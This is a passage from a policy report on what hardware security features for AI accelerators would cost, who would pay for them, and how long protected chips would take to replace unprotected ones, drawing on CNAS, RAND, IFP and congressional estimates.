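
of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all memory traffic would take about 11%, and encrypting only the connection to the host computer about 0.5%. At the selling price, these shares are worth roughly $1,000, $3,400 and $150 per chip.

The designer therefore has to choose between the 11% overhead of encryption and a cover around both the die and its memory, which costs money to make and repair. The true figures for encryption should be lower than the estimate, because dedicated circuits would be more efficient than the general-purpose arithmetic it assumes. Some customers already pay for encryption. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system encrypts every bus across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors to protect customers' models and data, VentureBeat reports.

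Extra power use, heat and delay could also damage sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that these burdens could reduce performance and that buyers might see the features as intrusive or unreliable. Foreign suppliers could then present their own chips as more neutral. The PUF's small size, 0.0125% of the die, would not address those buyers' concerns.

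### What CNAS and RAND concluded

In its January 2024 report, CNAS judged that "moderate development effort" could probably close the gaps between existing AI chips and the security module it proposed. It expected tamper protection to be the harder part, which is consistent with the two cost examples above. The report's summary gives no price per chip.

RAND's working paper of the same month pointed to the H100's existing counters, the cheap but weak option described earlier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running AI models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data connections. According to RAND, such sites can be built today with proven technologies. Guards and walls can protect thousands of unmodified accelerators at once, so the cost per chip may be low at a large site. But this protection depends on trusting whoever controls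 the building, so it defends against a foreign spy but not against an owner who wants to extract the keys.

### Who pays

A manufacturer could cover the added cost by raising its prices, accepting a smaller profit or persuading a government to contribute. Customers already pay for some of the necessary technology because they want to protect their own models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects this demand and US export controls to drive much of flexHEG's development. Customers have less reason to pay for the parts that restrict what they can do with the chip.

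CNAS proposed rewarding manufacturers with access to export markets. The Commerce Department would promise to allow certain sales, or not to extend restrictions to new countries, if a company built specified security features into its chips. The government would spend no public money on the research. Suppose a manufacturer added the $1,000 enclosure to a million chips, at a total cost of $1 billion, and made a profit of $20,000 on each chip sold. It would need 50,000 extra sales to recover the money, or 4,250 if it added the $85 PUF instead.

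The same promise could also give a company an incentive to meet the specification as cheaply as possible. The government would then need its own tests to find out whether the protection worked.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed a three-year research programme to produce a prototype and open specifications for industry to develop further. It would need about $30 million in public funding, private funding or both. The proposal, whose author also worked on flexHEG, argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology quickly on their own because much of the benefit goes to the public. The same budget would buy only about 1,000 AI accelerators at $30,000 each. It would not cover putting the design into any particular company's chip.

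Congress has no official estimate of what hardware changes would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the Commerce Department's export-control bureau $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten employees, but it does not estimate what exporters would spend on security mechanisms. Exporters already need a licence for advanced AI chips, so under the rules for such estimates, new licence conditions do not count as mandates on private companies. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required an analysis of these costs and recommendations for feasible, cost-effective mechanisms.

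### Waiting for new chips or adapting old ones

Even a cheap PUF cannot help an accelerator that left the factory without the circuits and start-up code to use it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding integrated flexHEG hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. After the new generation went on sale, another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips were no longer useful for frontier AI development. Together, that makes

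1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years to 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

from the moment the manufacturer begins active work. If work began in January 2027, protected chips would displace the others at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's estimate is similar, since Ansari reports that it allows a further four years for widespread deployment after development.

The second part of Petrie and Aarne's estimate depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. If the stock doubles every year, today's chips will make up only an eighth of it after three years, even if owners retire none of them. If it grows by 30% a year, they will still make up almost half. IFP warns that data centres built in the next few years will contain most future AI hardware, which would be true only if growth slowed considerably.

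Chips also remain valuable after they fall behind the frontier. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than efficiency. Owners therefore have little reason to scrap unprotected accelerators early, and a government that wanted to buy them back would have to pay a price that reflects their remaining value.

Retrofitting could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot, or replacing the network card or the module that manages the server. A retrofit could include large capacitors that destroy the chip with excess voltage, but fuses spread through the die have to be part of the original design. An add-on is also easier to disconnect than a circuit on the die, so it would probably need an enclosure. The supplier would also have to protect the chips between the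 factory and the workshop that installs the add-on. Replacing the network hardware that large cloud companies already have would be costly.

| Approach | Works on chips already sold? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits on the die | No | Years of waiting for new generations |
| Added processor and enclosure | Yes, if the owner hands over the hardware | Extra parts, and easier to disconnect |
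| New firmware | Yes, if the manufacturer signs it and the owner installs it | Relies on the chip's existing physical security |
| Software on the host computer | Yes, if the owner runs it | Cannot prevent the owner from using other software |

Firmware and software are the cheapest options because they add no hardware to the chip. CNAS's December 2024 paper cites an estimate that location checks in software alone would take less than $1 million of investment. In its January report, CNAS suggested that firmware could give exported chips an early form of operating licence. Neither would stop an owner from extracting a fused identity key, and an owner who has not agreed to updates can keep the old firmware. A manufacturer has more influence over chips it has not yet shipped, since it can install the new firmware before shipping and use rollback protection to keep it there.
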